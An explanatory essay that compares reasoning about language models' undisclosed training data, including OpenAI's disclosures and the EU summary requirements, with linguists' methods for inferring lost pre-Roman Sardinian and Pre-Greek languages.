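# Inferring Unseen Training Data from Model Behaviour, Compared with Inferring Lost Languages

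## What a lost language and unseen training data have in common

In historical linguistics, a substratum is a language whose speakers shifted to another language and left traces in it. Often nobody wrote the older language down, so linguists have to infer what it was like from those traces. People have begun to reason in a similar way about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model learns from a huge amount of text, most of which its developer keeps private. When the model develops an odd habit, observers often attribute it to something in that text.

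Sardinian descends from Latin, and a reader of Latin can recognise much of its vocabulary. The word for holly, *golóstiu*, is an exception. No known change could have turned the Latin word, *aquifolium*, into *golóstiu*. In *The pre-Roman elements of the Sardinian lexicon*, Swanenvleugel (2025) treats *golóstiu* as a word that survives from before the Romans came.

After OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. An outsider who noticed the change might have blamed fantasy novels, a gaming forum or a private joke among the people who rate answers, and would have had little way to choose between these explanations. OpenAI could search its own files, but no such files exist for *golóstiu*, and the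 last people who could have explained the word died many centuries ago.

### Inheritance, borrowing and language shift

An inherited word is one that generations of speakers have passed down from the language's own ancestor. Sardinian *dòmo*, "house", is inherited from Latin *domō*. A borrowed word is one that speakers take from another language while they go on speaking their own. Basque does not descend from Latin, but its speakers took their word for "king", *errege*, from Latin *regem*. They added a vowel at the front because Basque words could not begin with *r*. A word's etymology is the account of where it came from and how it reached its present form.

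Language shift is a larger event, in which a whole community gives up its language for another. This happened slowly on Sardinia after Rome annexed the island in 238 BCE. People still carved inscriptions in Punic, the language of the Carthaginian settlers, well into the time of the Roman emperors. Scholars disagree about how Latin spread into the mountains.

People who shift to a new language tend to keep place names and words for local plants, animals and terrain from the old one. If they learn the new language imperfectly, they may also bring over sounds and sentence patterns, which linguists call shift-induced interference. Their children then grow up with the result as ordinary speech. On Sardinia, the older language or languages left almost nothing besides such traces. Apart from Punic loans, Swanenvleugel counts one directly recorded word that anyone can identify, *nurac*, which appears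 in an inscription on one of the island's prehistoric stone towers, the *nuraghi*.

Linguists distinguish inherited words from the rest by using regular sound changes, which affect a sound in every word where the same conditions hold. For example, the Latin double *l* between vowels became a kind of *d* in Sardinian, pronounced with the tongue curled back. Latin *villa*, "country house", gave *bidda*, "village", and *pellem*, "skin", gave *pedde*. A linguist can therefore predict the form a Latin word should have in Sardinian today. A word that doesn't match the prediction needs another explanation. Speakers may have borrowed it after the change had ended, or reshaped it to resemble a more familiar word.

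The test needs both the Latin texts and the living dialects. With a lost language, one of these two kinds of evidence is missing. Swanenvleugel points out that comparison can prove a common origin only where the forms correspond regularly, since forms that merely look alike may do so by chance. So a linguist may be fairly confident that a word did not come from Latin and still know very little about its actual source.

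### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, and an oddity can enter at any of them.

The first product is a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, the words or pieces of words and other text that the model treats as single units. A common method is byte pair encoding, which starts with the smallest units of computer text, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats the step many thousands of times. Strings that are frequent in the sample therefore become single tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two publicly downloadable models whose tokenizer has 201,088 tokens.

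Next, in pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to make the right token more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They also collect ratings, in which a person or a model picks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The score may come from a program that checks a sum or from another model that rates tone. A habit can grow at this stage without any unusual text behind it. If the model occasionally uses a certain word, and the scoring happens to favour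 answers with that word, training will make the word more frequent.

Models also learn from other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the systems that generated training data for the model. A turn of phrase in GPT-6 Astra could therefore come from an earlier model's output, and trace back to something a person wrote only indirectly, if at all.

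This process has no equivalent of the sound laws that let a linguist derive *pedde* from *pellem*. Nobody can predict with comparable precision which sentence a model will later write because of a given page of training text. Even if all the training data were available, it would therefore still be unclear which text caused which behaviour.

### What developers disclose about data

Outsiders rarely see a model's training data. The gpt-oss model card discloses more than is usual in the industry, but it has less detail about the data than about the model. OpenAI published the tokenizer, gave the size of the larger model as 116.83 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and put its training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The card describes the pretraining text as "trillions of tokens" that leaned towards science, coding and general knowledge, was filtered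 for harmful content and stopped at June 2024. It has one line on the post-training data, about problems from "coding, math, science, and more".

OpenAI discloses less about its more powerful models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, is very long, but its section on data and training has only one sentence describing the data. That sentence says OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits some of the model's better behaviour to improvements in the composition of its pretraining data, but the data section does not describe those improvements. Only OpenAI can therefore check the claim that this unseen data changed the model's behaviour.

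Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that this is partly so that people can exercise their rights over copyright and personal data. The form that providers fill in sets only a "common minimal baseline", according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

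OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra show how much that baseline reveals. OpenAI gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of the form's three options, which has no upper limit. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI dates its own web crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026. The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI instead lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". The training data may also include users' conversations with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals. OpenAI does not say how many professionals it used, what their trades were or what instructions it gave them.

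Other companies are no more forthcoming. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 such summaries by 7 August 2026 and thought another 20 were missing. The group reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers cited Common Crawl, an archive published in dated editions, without stating which edition, so no one can look up which pages a model could have been trained on. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+.

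California also has a disclosure law, but it calls for high-level summaries and does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Even a list would leave some questions open. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects that such laws do not reveal the practices, standards and rationales behind the data. The developer may not know some of these either. A person who prefers one answer to another does not have to record which phrase decided the choice. OpenAI unknowingly rewarded mentions of goblins, so there was no decision to record, and its staff had to reconstruct the preference from outputs and scores.

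### Presence, source and cause

"It must have been in the training data" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next. Each meaning has a rough counterpart in the study of lost languages.

| Claim | About a model | About a language |
|---|---|---|
| Presence claim | A given text was in the training data | The word is not inherited |
| Source claim | A certain site, book or group of people supplied that text | The word came from language X |
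| Causal claim | The model would have behaved differently without that data | Contact with language X caused the change |

Holly is a case where the first claim holds and the second fails. The Sardinian word, *golóstiu*, is not inherited from Latin, and Basque has a nearly identical word for the same tree, *gorosti*. Swanenvleugel rejects the conclusion, drawn by some scholars, that the ancient Sardinians spoke a relative of Basque. Very few of the proposed Sardinian–Basque pairs survive scrutiny, and the holly word has likely relatives in Greek and in the Occitan of southern France, far outside the territory where people are known to have spoken Basque. Speakers of Basque and of Sardinian more probably each took the word from a third language, now lost.

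A lost language can leave words in a later one without having caused every resemblance between them. Sardinian *tséurra*, "sprout", comes from Punic. Some dialects in the island's mountainous centre have also replaced an old *k* with a glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh". The linguist Max Leopold Wagner compared this sound with the sound systems of the Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Punic. The resemblance is real, but later research, which Swanenvleugel follows, found that the change is too recent to tell us anything about a pre-Roman language.

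The same gaps exist with models. Suppose a chatbot recites a famous poem without a mistake. The poem was almost certainly in its training data, but a particular poetry website may not have supplied it, since hundreds of other pages carry the same lines. Even if the website did supply a copy, removing that copy might make no difference, because the model would have learned the poem from the others.

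The first row of the table is the loosest pairing. Linguists can make the negative claim that something in Sardinian was "not inherited" because Latin is so thoroughly documented that a gap in the record is evidence. The corresponding claim about a model is the positive one that something was present in its training data, and outsiders have no comparable record of that data. Even when the claim is true, it often explains little, since almost any common expression will occur somewhere among more than ten trillion tokens, and its presence there tells us almost nothing about why a model overuses it.

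Students of Sardinian have a working rule for explaining odd words, and Swanenvleugel accordingly prefers a plausible Latin etymology, where one exists, to any lost language. This puts the burden of proof on whoever invokes the lost language, which is reasonable because a language without records can be given whatever properties the argument needs. The same is true of unseen training data, except that a developer can 

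disclose its data, while nobody can ask the speakers of a lost language for records. If outsiders had to carry the whole burden of proof, a developer could defeat any claim about its data by keeping the data closed.

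## Sardinian words with no Latin source

Linguists can seldom check whether a word was missing from a language's ancestor, because most ancestors left no texts. Nobody wrote down the common ancestor of Latin, Greek and Sanskrit, so a word that looks foreign in Greek may be an inherited word whose relatives have died out. This is a constant problem in the study of Pre-Greek, the lost language spoken in Greece before Greek. Sardinian is easier because its ancestor, Latin, is so well recorded. Swanenvleugel treats any Sardinian word without a Latin counterpart as suspect from the start, even if nothing else about it is odd.

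Swanenvleugel examines 164 words suspected of having no Latin source. Of these, 61 are for plants, 48 for animals and 33 for features of the landscape, and the other 22 range from "bran" to "evil spirit". Earlier scholars had attributed many of them to a pre-Roman language. Swanenvleugel sorts them by six criteria, listed roughly from the strongest to the weakest: a missing etymology, irregular correspondence, unusual sound sequences, unusual word formation, subject area and limited distribution.

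### The six criteria

*Líttu*, "dense forest", has no accepted etymology, and Wagner called it "probably pre-Roman", apparently for that reason alone. Another scholar derived it from Latin *īliceus*, "of the holm oak", but that word should have produced a different consonant in the dialects around the town of Nuoro. Swanenvleugel tentatively suggests that Latin *līvidus*, "bluish, dark", became *líttu* in the same way that *frīgidus* became *fríttu*, "cold". The suggestion may be wrong, but it shows that the lack of an accepted etymology is weak evidence for a pre-Roman origin, because someone may still find a Latin source.

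The Sardinian word for "hare", *lèppere*, is clearly related to Latin *lepus*, *leporis*, but its double *p* cannot come regularly from the single *p* in Latin. Portuguese *láparo*, "young rabbit", also points to an old double *p*, and the Greeks of ancient Marseille called a rabbit *leberís*. Wagner and the linguist Vittorio Bertoldi concluded that several peoples, including the Romans, had separately borrowed the same older word. Irregularity can also have a purely local cause. In the village of Orani, the name for holly is *kóstiu*, without the expected *l*, and Swanenvleugel suspects the influence of *kòsti*, "maple".

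Some sound sequences in Sardinian could not have come from Latin. Around Nuoro, Sardinian has a sound like the *th* in "thin", which linguists write as θ. In inherited words it comes regularly from a Latin *t* or *c* followed by a short *i* or *e* and another vowel, so *puteus*, "well", became *púθθu*. Inherited Latin words did not begin with such sequences, so an inherited Sardinian word should not begin with θ. It also should not have θ directly before *i*. *Θiòkkoro*, the name of a prickly plant, bristly ox-tongue, breaks both rules. Swanenvleugel lists nearly forty obscure words with θ, most of which begin with it.

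Even so, people in the village of Bitti say *θèrpes* for "snake", which comes from Latin *serpes*; they later replaced the *s* with θ. A θ that is foreign may also have come from a language we know. *Θíppiri*, "rosemary", matches *zibbir*, which ancient authors recorded as Punic.

An unexpected ending can suggest that a word has no Latin source. Latin nouns generally reached Sardinian in the accusative, the form for the object of a verb, and its usual singular endings *-am*, *-um* and *-em* became *-a*, *-u* and *-e*. Only a small group of Latin nouns could regularly give a final *-i*, as in *síti*, "thirst", so *orrolári*, "dog rose", may not come from Latin. The linguist Giulio Paulis explained it as Latin *rubus*, "bramble", joined to a derivative of *kúlu*, "arse", because the plant is a laxative. Swanenvleugel objects that this derivation should have produced a final *-e*. Only one village's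 form resembles *kúlu*, and speakers who noticed the similarity may have reshaped it later. But a final *-i* doesn't prove that a word comes from a lost language. Sardinian has many Catalan loans in *-éri*, and its speakers often add an echo of the last vowel to a word that ends in a consonant, as they did when *θíppiri* developed from *zibbir*.

The last two criteria depend less on a word's form. One is its subject area. Plant names often survive a change of language, so Wagner took *frámmiu*, "heather", to be pre-Roman. Paulis derived it from Latin *flammeus*, "fiery", because heather makes good firewood, and Swanenvleugel agrees because the sounds correspond exactly. Latin speakers also had plenty of plant names. Subject area is more useful for working out what kind of contact two peoples had, once the borrowed words are known, than for deciding where any one word came from.

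Where a word occurs can be similarly misleading about its origin. A word found in every Romance language probably comes from Latin, the ancestor of the family, while one found only in Sardinia, such as *orgòsa*, "marshy place", could come from a language of the island. But Latin words sometimes survive in only one region. Sardinian *yánna*, "door", comes from Latin *ianua*, which most other Romance languages replaced with descendants of *porta*.

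### "Marten" and "cove"

A word that meets several criteria is stronger evidence of a non-Latin source than a word that meets one, but it may still come from Latin. *Skírru*, or *iṡbírru*, "marten", meets three. It is an animal name, it has this meaning only in Sardinia, and it corresponds irregularly to Latin *sciurus*, "squirrel". Swanenvleugel nevertheless thinks it probably comes from *sciurus*. In this account, speakers transferred the name from one small climbing animal to another and swapped two neighbouring sounds, turning *skiur-* into *skuir-*. No sound law predicts the swap, but similar changes occur elsewhere, as when English *brid* became *bird*.

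The animal's history is another reason for caution. According to *Spring diet of the pine marten in Sardinia, Italy*, people may have introduced martens to the island in Roman times or a little earlier. If the Romans brought them, the islanders would have had no pre-Roman name to pass on. Sardinians have also given the animal many names since then. The University of Sassari (2025) lists nine, three of which look like versions of this word.

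*Kála*, "cove", by contrast, has regular sounds, and Spanish, Catalan, Italian and Corsican all have the same word with the same meaning. It is unusual only because it lacks a reliable Latin etymology. Some scholars derive it from *calāre*, "to lower", a verb that Latin took from Greek, and this remains possible for the sense "cove".

In the chapter on landscape, however, Swanenvleugel separates two meanings of *kála*. The word for a cove must be a later loan from Spanish, Catalan or Italian. In the dialects around Nuoro, *kála* means an animal's home, such as a fox's den or an anthill, which a recent loan of a seafaring term would not easily explain. Swanenvleugel treats this second *kála* as pre-Roman and related to the word for "cove" in the other languages. If that is right, one ancient word reached Sardinian twice, first from a lost language and centuries later from Spanish, Catalan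 or Italian. The two words have the same form, so linguists can distinguish them only by their meanings and by where people use them.

Linguists who prefer a plausible Latin etymology to a lost language must still decide how much irregularity a plausible etymology may contain. Some accept an odd sound change or shift of meaning to keep a Latin source, while others infer a lost language from the same oddity. Swanenvleugel does not favour either approach as a general rule, because inherited words do develop irregularly and people do borrow from languages that left no records. Scholars have to choose word by word, and Swanenvleugel admits that the choice is partly a matter of intuition.

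### Place names

Place names are among the most durable traces of a lost language. The name of the mountain town Orgosolo seems to share an element with *orgòsa*, the word for a marshy place. Place names can also preserve a little grammar. *Gennor* and *Mandara* in early records later became *Gennos* and *Mandas*, as speakers replaced the *r* ending with *-s*, the plural ending inherited from Latin. The linguist Benvenuto Terracini concluded that *-r* had marked the plural in the lost language, and Swanenvleugel finds this convincing.

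But usually nobody knows what an ancient place name meant. A linguist comparing two words for holly can check the meaning as well as the sound, but with two old town names often has only the sound. Swanenvleugel shows the danger of relying on sound alone, using names whose history we know. León in Spain comes from the Latin for "legion", while Lyon in France comes from a Gaulish name meaning "stronghold of Lug", a god. Almería in Spain has an Arabic name, and Almere in the Netherlands is named after a "big lake". Without that history, we might take either pair as evidence that an ancient people had settled in both places.

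For this reason Swanenvleugel uses place names only to check features that ordinary words have already revealed, not to show that two languages were related. Other scholars rely on them far more. Blasco Ferrer (2015) places the early languages of the Sardinians and the Basques on one family tree, and the book *Paleosardo* uses field names from central Sardinia to argue for a prehistoric migration from the Iberian peninsula. But when nobody knows what a name meant, it can be made to fit very different theories. *Unveiling the Enigmatic Origins of Sardinian Toponyms* (Ong and Perono Cacciafoco, 2022) points out that twentieth-century scholars explained European place names largely from Proto-Indo-European, the reconstructed ancestor of Latin and Greek but not of Basque.

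### Chance resemblance

Ordinary words can also look alike by accident, especially short ones. The expected number of accidental matches is the number of comparisons multiplied by the chance of an accidental match in each.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a linguist compares each of 50 obscure Sardinian plant names with each of 50 plant names in another language, and accepts matches between names for different plants. If two unrelated names both begin with *al-* once in 200 comparisons, the linguist should expect 12.5 accidental matches in the 2,500 comparisons. If a longer sequence such as *golosti* matches by accident once in 100,000 comparisons, the expected number is 0.025, so only about one such search in forty would produce any accidental matches.

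Swanenvleugel discusses a real case of each kind. Sardinian *aláṡe*, "butcher's broom", has a proposed relative in Provençal *árẹ*, "broom". The two words share only a reconstructed *al-*, the rest of the Sardinian word has to be explained away as a suffix, and the plants are different. The words for holly agree much more closely. Basque *gorosti* goes back to an older *golosti*, and so does Sardinian *golóstiu*, whose final *-u* is a later addition, and both words mean "holly". Swanenvleugel calls the holly match "compelling" and the match on *al-* only "possible".

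Being strict about meaning also reduces the risk. If the linguist in the invented example compares only names for the same plant, the number of comparisons falls from 2,500 to 50, and the expected number of false matches on *al-* falls from 12.5 to 0.25. Swanenvleugel allows a word's meaning to shift from "maple" to "ash tree", since both are trees, but not from "poppy" to "lady", which would require a story about ancient customs that nobody can verify.

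This strictness also excludes some true connections. Sardinian *fíkatu*, "liver", comes from the Latin word for "fig", but without written records that etymology would have been rejected under the rule. Swanenvleugel accepts this loss, arguing that a few strong comparisons are a better basis for prehistory than many weak ones.

The number of comparisons should include the failed ones, which scholars rarely report. A linguist who searches ten languages in this way makes 25,000 comparisons and should expect 0.25 accidental matches even for a sequence as long as *golosti*. The same multiplication applies when someone searches a web archive for phrases that resemble a chatbot's.

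A low expected number counts only against accident, and does not show who borrowed the word from whom.

### What survives of the lost language

Scholars had proposed relatives elsewhere around the Mediterranean for 33 of the obscure Sardinian words. Swanenvleugel accepts 21 of these proposals, including the one based on *al-*, which is marked with a question mark. Many of the accepted words have relatives in more than one region.

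| Region | Matches with Sardinian that Swanenvleugel accepts |
|---|---|
| Southern France | 17 |
| Central Italy | 12 |
| Iberian peninsula | 11 or 12 |
| Southern Italy and Sicily | 9 |
| Corsica | 7 |
| Northern Italy | 6 |
| Aegean and Balkans | 5, some of them uncertain |

Corsica lies just north of Sardinia, so its low figure is surprising. Swanenvleugel suggests that Latin may have replaced the older speech there more thoroughly, or that medieval Tuscan influence displaced local words. The counts therefore depend partly on which older words later languages preserved, and a region with few matches may once have had many.

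Most of the Iberian matches also occur in southern France, as do most of those from central Italy. Swanenvleugel infers from this overlap that people once spoke related languages in Sardinia and along the mainland coast from north-eastern Spain to Italy. Scholars had long argued for a lost "Mediterranean" language with branches as far away as the Caucasus, and Swanenvleugel revives only the western part of that idea.

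Identifying this language is much harder. The ancient Iberian language, known from inscriptions found between south-eastern Spain and the Languedoc, covered much of the right territory. But those inscriptions offer little evidence that Iberian had an *m*, a sound that occurs in several of the shared words, including those for "rockrose" and "hillock". Iberian may also have spread to that territory too late. Etruscan, the language of ancient Tuscany, fits the location of the matches from central Italy, but only one Sardinian word has a convincing counterpart in recorded Etruscan.

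Basque does worse, despite the holly word, and appears in only five of the accepted matches. Two of its five words contain an *m*, which early Basque lacked, and two others may be later formations or loans. Swanenvleugel also rejects a direct link to Berber, the language family of North Africa's indigenous peoples, and thinks the words Sardinian shares with it came through Punic.

The evidence favours a single language, or a group of closely related varieties, spoken across all of Sardinia alongside Punic. Swanenvleugel finds no regional pattern in the sounds of the pre-Roman words, and those with related words overseas occur all over the island. Two prefixes, one with *k* and one with θ, occur in largely separate areas, but they look like local variants of a single prefix. Some Sardinians call the poppy *θánda* and others call it *ánna*, so the θ was probably once a separate prefix.

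Swanenvleugel is fairly confident of only a few features of the lost language: a sound that Sardinian rendered as θ, words that ended in consonants, and a handful of prefixes and suffixes. The study could not confirm an earlier theory that the language's vowels had to harmonise within a word, or establish whether it died out before Punic. Showing that the lost language changed Sardinian grammar is harder still, and the linguist Sarah Thomason has set out separate requirements for claims of that kind.

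Swanenvleugel also cannot rule out other languages in smaller pockets of the island. Today, some communities in Sardinia speak Catalan or dialects of Ligurian and Corsican, and Italian is used everywhere. If Italian one day replaced all the others, a linguist working only from the traces they left in it would probably not recover the full mixture. Swanenvleugel sees no reason to assume that ancient Sardinia was any simpler.

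## Pre-Greek and the danger of circular argument

Greek descends from Proto-Indo-European, which, unlike Latin, is known only through reconstruction. Linguists disagree about some of its sounds, so whether a Greek word counts as inherited depends partly on which reconstruction a linguist accepts.

One example is *agathós*, "good", which some linguists connect with a root that contains the vowel *a* and also gave English *good*. Linguists at Leiden University generally deny that Proto-Indo-European had an *a* of its own. Partly for this reason, Robert Beekes of Leiden argued in 1996 that *agathós* came from a lost European language. Verhasselt objects in *The Pre-Greek Linguistic Substratum* (2011) that most modern scholars accept the vowel, and thinks *agathós* is most likely an inherited compound meaning "made great" or "doing great things". Beekes left both possibilities open in his *Etymological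 Dictionary of Greek* (2010).

Scholars agree that Greek took many words from other languages. Its speakers reached Greece around 2000 BCE, where they met other peoples and unfamiliar plants and animals. *Etymological and Methodological Observations on the ‹PG› and ‹PG?› Vocabulary* (De Decker 2016) cites an estimate by the linguist Anna Morpurgo Davies that only 40% of Greek vocabulary is inherited. Beekes's dictionary uses the label "PG" for "Pre-Greek" and adds a question mark where he was unsure. Scholars disagree about whether most of the borrowed words came from a single lost language, and whether anyone can describe its sounds.

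### From variant forms to a sound system

In an earlier article of the same title (2009), Verhasselt traces the present theory to a 1956 paper by F. B. J. Kuiper on the Greek word for "human being". Kuiper supervised the dissertations of Beekes and Edzard Furnée. Furnée spent twenty years studying more than 4,000 Greek words and published the result in 1972. According to *Unde vēnistī?*, a later Leiden study of loanwords in Latin and its relatives, he was dissatisfied with earlier scholars because they had assigned words to a lost language without examining the sounds in detail.

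Furnée mainly collected Greek words that occur in more than one form. For instance, Greek authors call pumice *kísēris* or *kísēlis*. Other words vary between *p*, *b* and *ph*, have an extra *n* in some texts, or sometimes lack their first vowel. Regular sound change should give an inherited word only one form in each dialect, so this variation needs an explanation.

Furnée's explanation was that people keep altering emotionally charged words, such as insults and pet names. But many of the words he studied were technical terms, so he suggested that farming had great emotional value for the Pre-Greeks and that their tools had sexual symbolism. Verhasselt considers the theory untenable.

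Beekes thought instead that the variation arose when Greeks tried to pronounce foreign sounds. Greek distinguished *p*, *b* and *ph* (a *p* followed by a puff of air). In Beekes's reconstruction, Pre-Greek had only one sound for these three, which Greeks heard sometimes as *p*, sometimes as *b* and sometimes as *ph*. He also thought Pre-Greek distinguished plain consonants from those pronounced with a hint of *y* or *w*, so that it had *p*, *py* and *pw*, and the same three versions of *t*, *k*, *s*, *r*, *l*, *m* and *n*.

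Some of the evidence for this system comes from Linear B, a script used in Bronze Age Greece, rather than from variant forms. Linear B has a sign for each syllable, including special signs for syllables such as *rja*, *pja*, *twe* and *nwa*. Beekes inferred that the script was originally used to write a language in which *rj*, *pj*, *tw* and *nw* were single consonants.

Furnée's lists also allow a rough test of the idea that Greeks chose among *p*, *b* and *ph* more or less at random. If they did, all three pairings should be fairly common, and the same should be true of *t* and *k* and their counterparts. Verhasselt reports that the three pairings of *p*-like sounds occur 28, 53 and 43 times, and those of *t*-like sounds 16, 27 and 26 times. But among the *k*-like sounds, *g* alternates with *kh* only 5 times, while the other two pairings occur 55 and 51 times. One reviewer of Furnée suggested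 that Pre-Greek had two kinds of consonant, one stronger than the other. Verhasselt finds this reasonable for the *k*-like sounds but not for the rest. So neither a purely random choice nor this simple alternative explains the pattern in the counts.

The other well-known evidence is the ending *-nth-*, which occurs in place names such as *Kórinthos* (Corinth) and in ordinary words such as *erébinthos*, "chickpea". Most scholars consider it Pre-Greek because they cannot derive it from Proto-Indo-European by regular sound changes. Beekes listed 132 Pre-Greek suffixes and treated *-nth-* as one of many made of a vowel and a consonant that could take an extra *n*.

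Many scholars also connect *-nth-* with *-nda*, a common ending of place names in ancient Turkey. Verhasselt thinks it safer to treat them as separate, because linguists can explain *-nda* as Indo-European and because, with one possible exception, the two endings never occur with the same root in place names. For instance, no *Korinda* across the Aegean matches the Greek Corinth. The linguist Françoise Bader explained *-nth-* itself as a combination of sounds inherited from Indo-European. Few scholars agree with her, but her proposal shows that even the best-known Pre-Greek suffix has a competing Indo-European explanation.

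### Asparagus

Athenians called asparagus *aspháragos*, and most other Greeks called it *aspáragos*. The two forms mean the same thing and differ only slightly, so they are almost certainly variants of one word.

A linguist would look first for an inherited source. Lithuanian *spurgas*, "sprout", and a similar word for "shoot" in Avestan, an ancient language of Iran, are possible relatives. Both fit the meaning and have *s*, *p*, *r* and *g* in the right order. But neither explains why the Greek word begins with *a*, or why it has *ph* in one dialect and *p* in another.

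Beekes's system accounts for both oddities. The single Pre-Greek sound could become either *p* or *ph* in Greek, and Pre-Greek words often have an extra vowel at the front. On this view, the Lithuanian and Avestan words merely look similar.

However, Athenians also said *sphóngos* where others said *spóngos*, "sponge", and *sphóndylos* where others said *spóndylos*, "vertebra". They may have tended to pronounce *sp* as *sph*, in which case the variation arose within Greek and is not evidence of where the word for asparagus came from. A defender of Beekes could reply that the words for sponge and vertebra may be foreign too. To decide, linguists would need to know whether Athenians made the same change in words that are certainly inherited. Without that evidence, the extra *a* is some reason to suspect that the word for asparagus is foreign, but it does not indicate which language the word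 came from.

### How the argument becomes circular

Suppose a linguist collects all the Greek words that have no accepted etymology, finds that many of them vary in form, and concludes that variation is typical of Pre-Greek. The linguist then finds another word that varies but has a possible Indo-European etymology, and calls it Pre-Greek because it varies. Adding this word to the collection makes variation seem even more typical of Pre-Greek.

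The linguist's mistake is never having counted how often inherited words vary. In an invented sample of 1,000 Greek words, 400 are inherited and 600 are foreign, in line with Morpurgo Davies's estimate. If 30% of the foreign words vary and only 10% of the inherited ones do, then 180 of the 220 varying words are foreign, or about 82%. If 30% of the inherited words vary too, then 180 of the 300 varying words are foreign, or 60%. That is the same as the share of foreign words in the whole sample, so variation is no evidence that a word is foreign. A linguist who collects words because they vary cannot tell which case is real.

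Merlin (2020), in *"Pre-Greek" between Theories and Linguistic Data*, re-examines seven of the dictionary's entries and makes a related criticism. In her view, Beekes treated variants as proof in themselves that a word was Pre-Greek. The dictionary calls *kísēris*, "pumice", Pre-Greek "without a doubt" because its spelling varies between *r* and *l*. It also gives *geîson*, the projecting edge of a roof, as possibly Pre-Greek because its origin is unknown. An ancient geographical dictionary records a similar word, *gissa*, "stone", from the Carian language of south-western Turkey, but Merlin concludes that the evidence is too weak to establish either origin.

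Merlin also warns against relying on suffixes, since speakers can add a borrowed suffix to native words. English, for instance, borrowed *-able* from French and added it to the inherited verb *drink* to make *drinkable*. So a Pre-Greek suffix would not prove that the rest of the word was Pre-Greek.

De Decker's main complaint is that Beekes allowed so many variations that nobody could prove the theory wrong. In Beekes's account a *y*-coloured consonant could lose its colouring, change the vowel next to it, add an *i* before or after itself, or become double. Beekes wrote that "we cannot predict how a Pre-Greek form will appear in Greek". That is reasonable for an unknown language, but it means linguists cannot make the kind of predictions they can make about inherited words. De Decker quotes Meissner's 2014 criticism that the method gives an impression of uncontrollable arbitrariness.

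Suppose that the first vowel of the asparagus word may be missing, its *p* may also be *b* or *ph*, its *r* may be *l*, its *g* may also be *k* or *kh*, and an *n* may come before the *g*. The word then has 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible forms, even if its other vowels never change. A linguist who searches a large dictionary for all 72 forms will find more chance matches than one who searches for a single form.

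Many of the variants come from a dictionary of rare words that Hesychius compiled in the fifth century CE. Furnée and Beekes valued it because it may preserve very old words. Verhasselt replies that some of its entries may be copying errors or recent loans. If one form of a word comes from Homer and another from Hesychius, more than a thousand years separate them, and Greeks could have changed the word themselves in that time.

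To avoid circularity, Verhasselt proposes separating the words recorded early from the late entries and from words that may have come from other known languages. A linguist could then work out the features of Pre-Greek from the early group alone and check whether those features recur together in the other groups. Similarly, someone who attributes a chatbot's odd phrases to one hidden website should not use the style of those phrases to attribute more phrases to the site without separate evidence that the first ones came from it.

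### Words that may be inherited after all

De Decker re-examined some of Beekes's entries individually. The article on words beginning with N covers about 20 according to its summary, but about 15 according to its main text. A companion article, *An Etymological Case Study on the ‹PG› and ‹PG?› Vocabulary* (2016), covers about 20 beginning with M. For each word, De Decker considers another explanation at least as likely as a Pre-Greek origin.

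One of the words is *naós*, "temple". De Decker derives it from the same root as *naíō*, "dwell", so that a temple was originally a god's dwelling place. Beekes himself thought this etymology quite possible, but mentioned that Furnée had argued for a Pre-Greek origin because the word has variants with an *i*, such as *naiós*. De Decker points out that these variants are late and sees no reason to doubt that the word is inherited.

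The other example is the name of the Macedonians. *Makedṓn*, "Macedonian", resembles *makednós*, "tall", and *makrós*, "long", and an old explanation is that it meant people who lived on the high plains. Beekes accepted that the meaning might suggest a link with *makrós*, but he still labelled the words Pre-Greek, partly because "Macedonian" also has the form *Makétēs*, with *t* instead of *d*. De Decker thinks the *t* may belong to a different suffix, *-étēs*, which also occurs in *oikétēs*, "house slave". If so, *Makedṓn* and *Makétēs* were formed from the same root with different suffixes, and the *t* is not a variant of the *d*.

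De Decker chose entries for which another explanation seemed possible, so these articles do not measure how often Beekes was wrong. Some of the alternatives are also speculative. Inherited etymologies, like Pre-Greek ones, can depend on unrecorded steps. For example, De Decker favours a theory that *mákar*, "blessed", began as a noun meaning "blessedness", but no surviving text contains that noun.

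Beekes stated a rule in 1996 that would guard against much of this criticism. He wrote that the starting point should be that a word in an Indo-European language is Indo-European "unless this proves not to be the case". His later rule was that linguists should assume words already known to be foreign are Pre-Greek unless they have reason to think otherwise. The two rules are compatible, but De Decker objects that when an inherited and a Pre-Greek origin were both possible, Beekes preferred the Pre-Greek one without explaining why.

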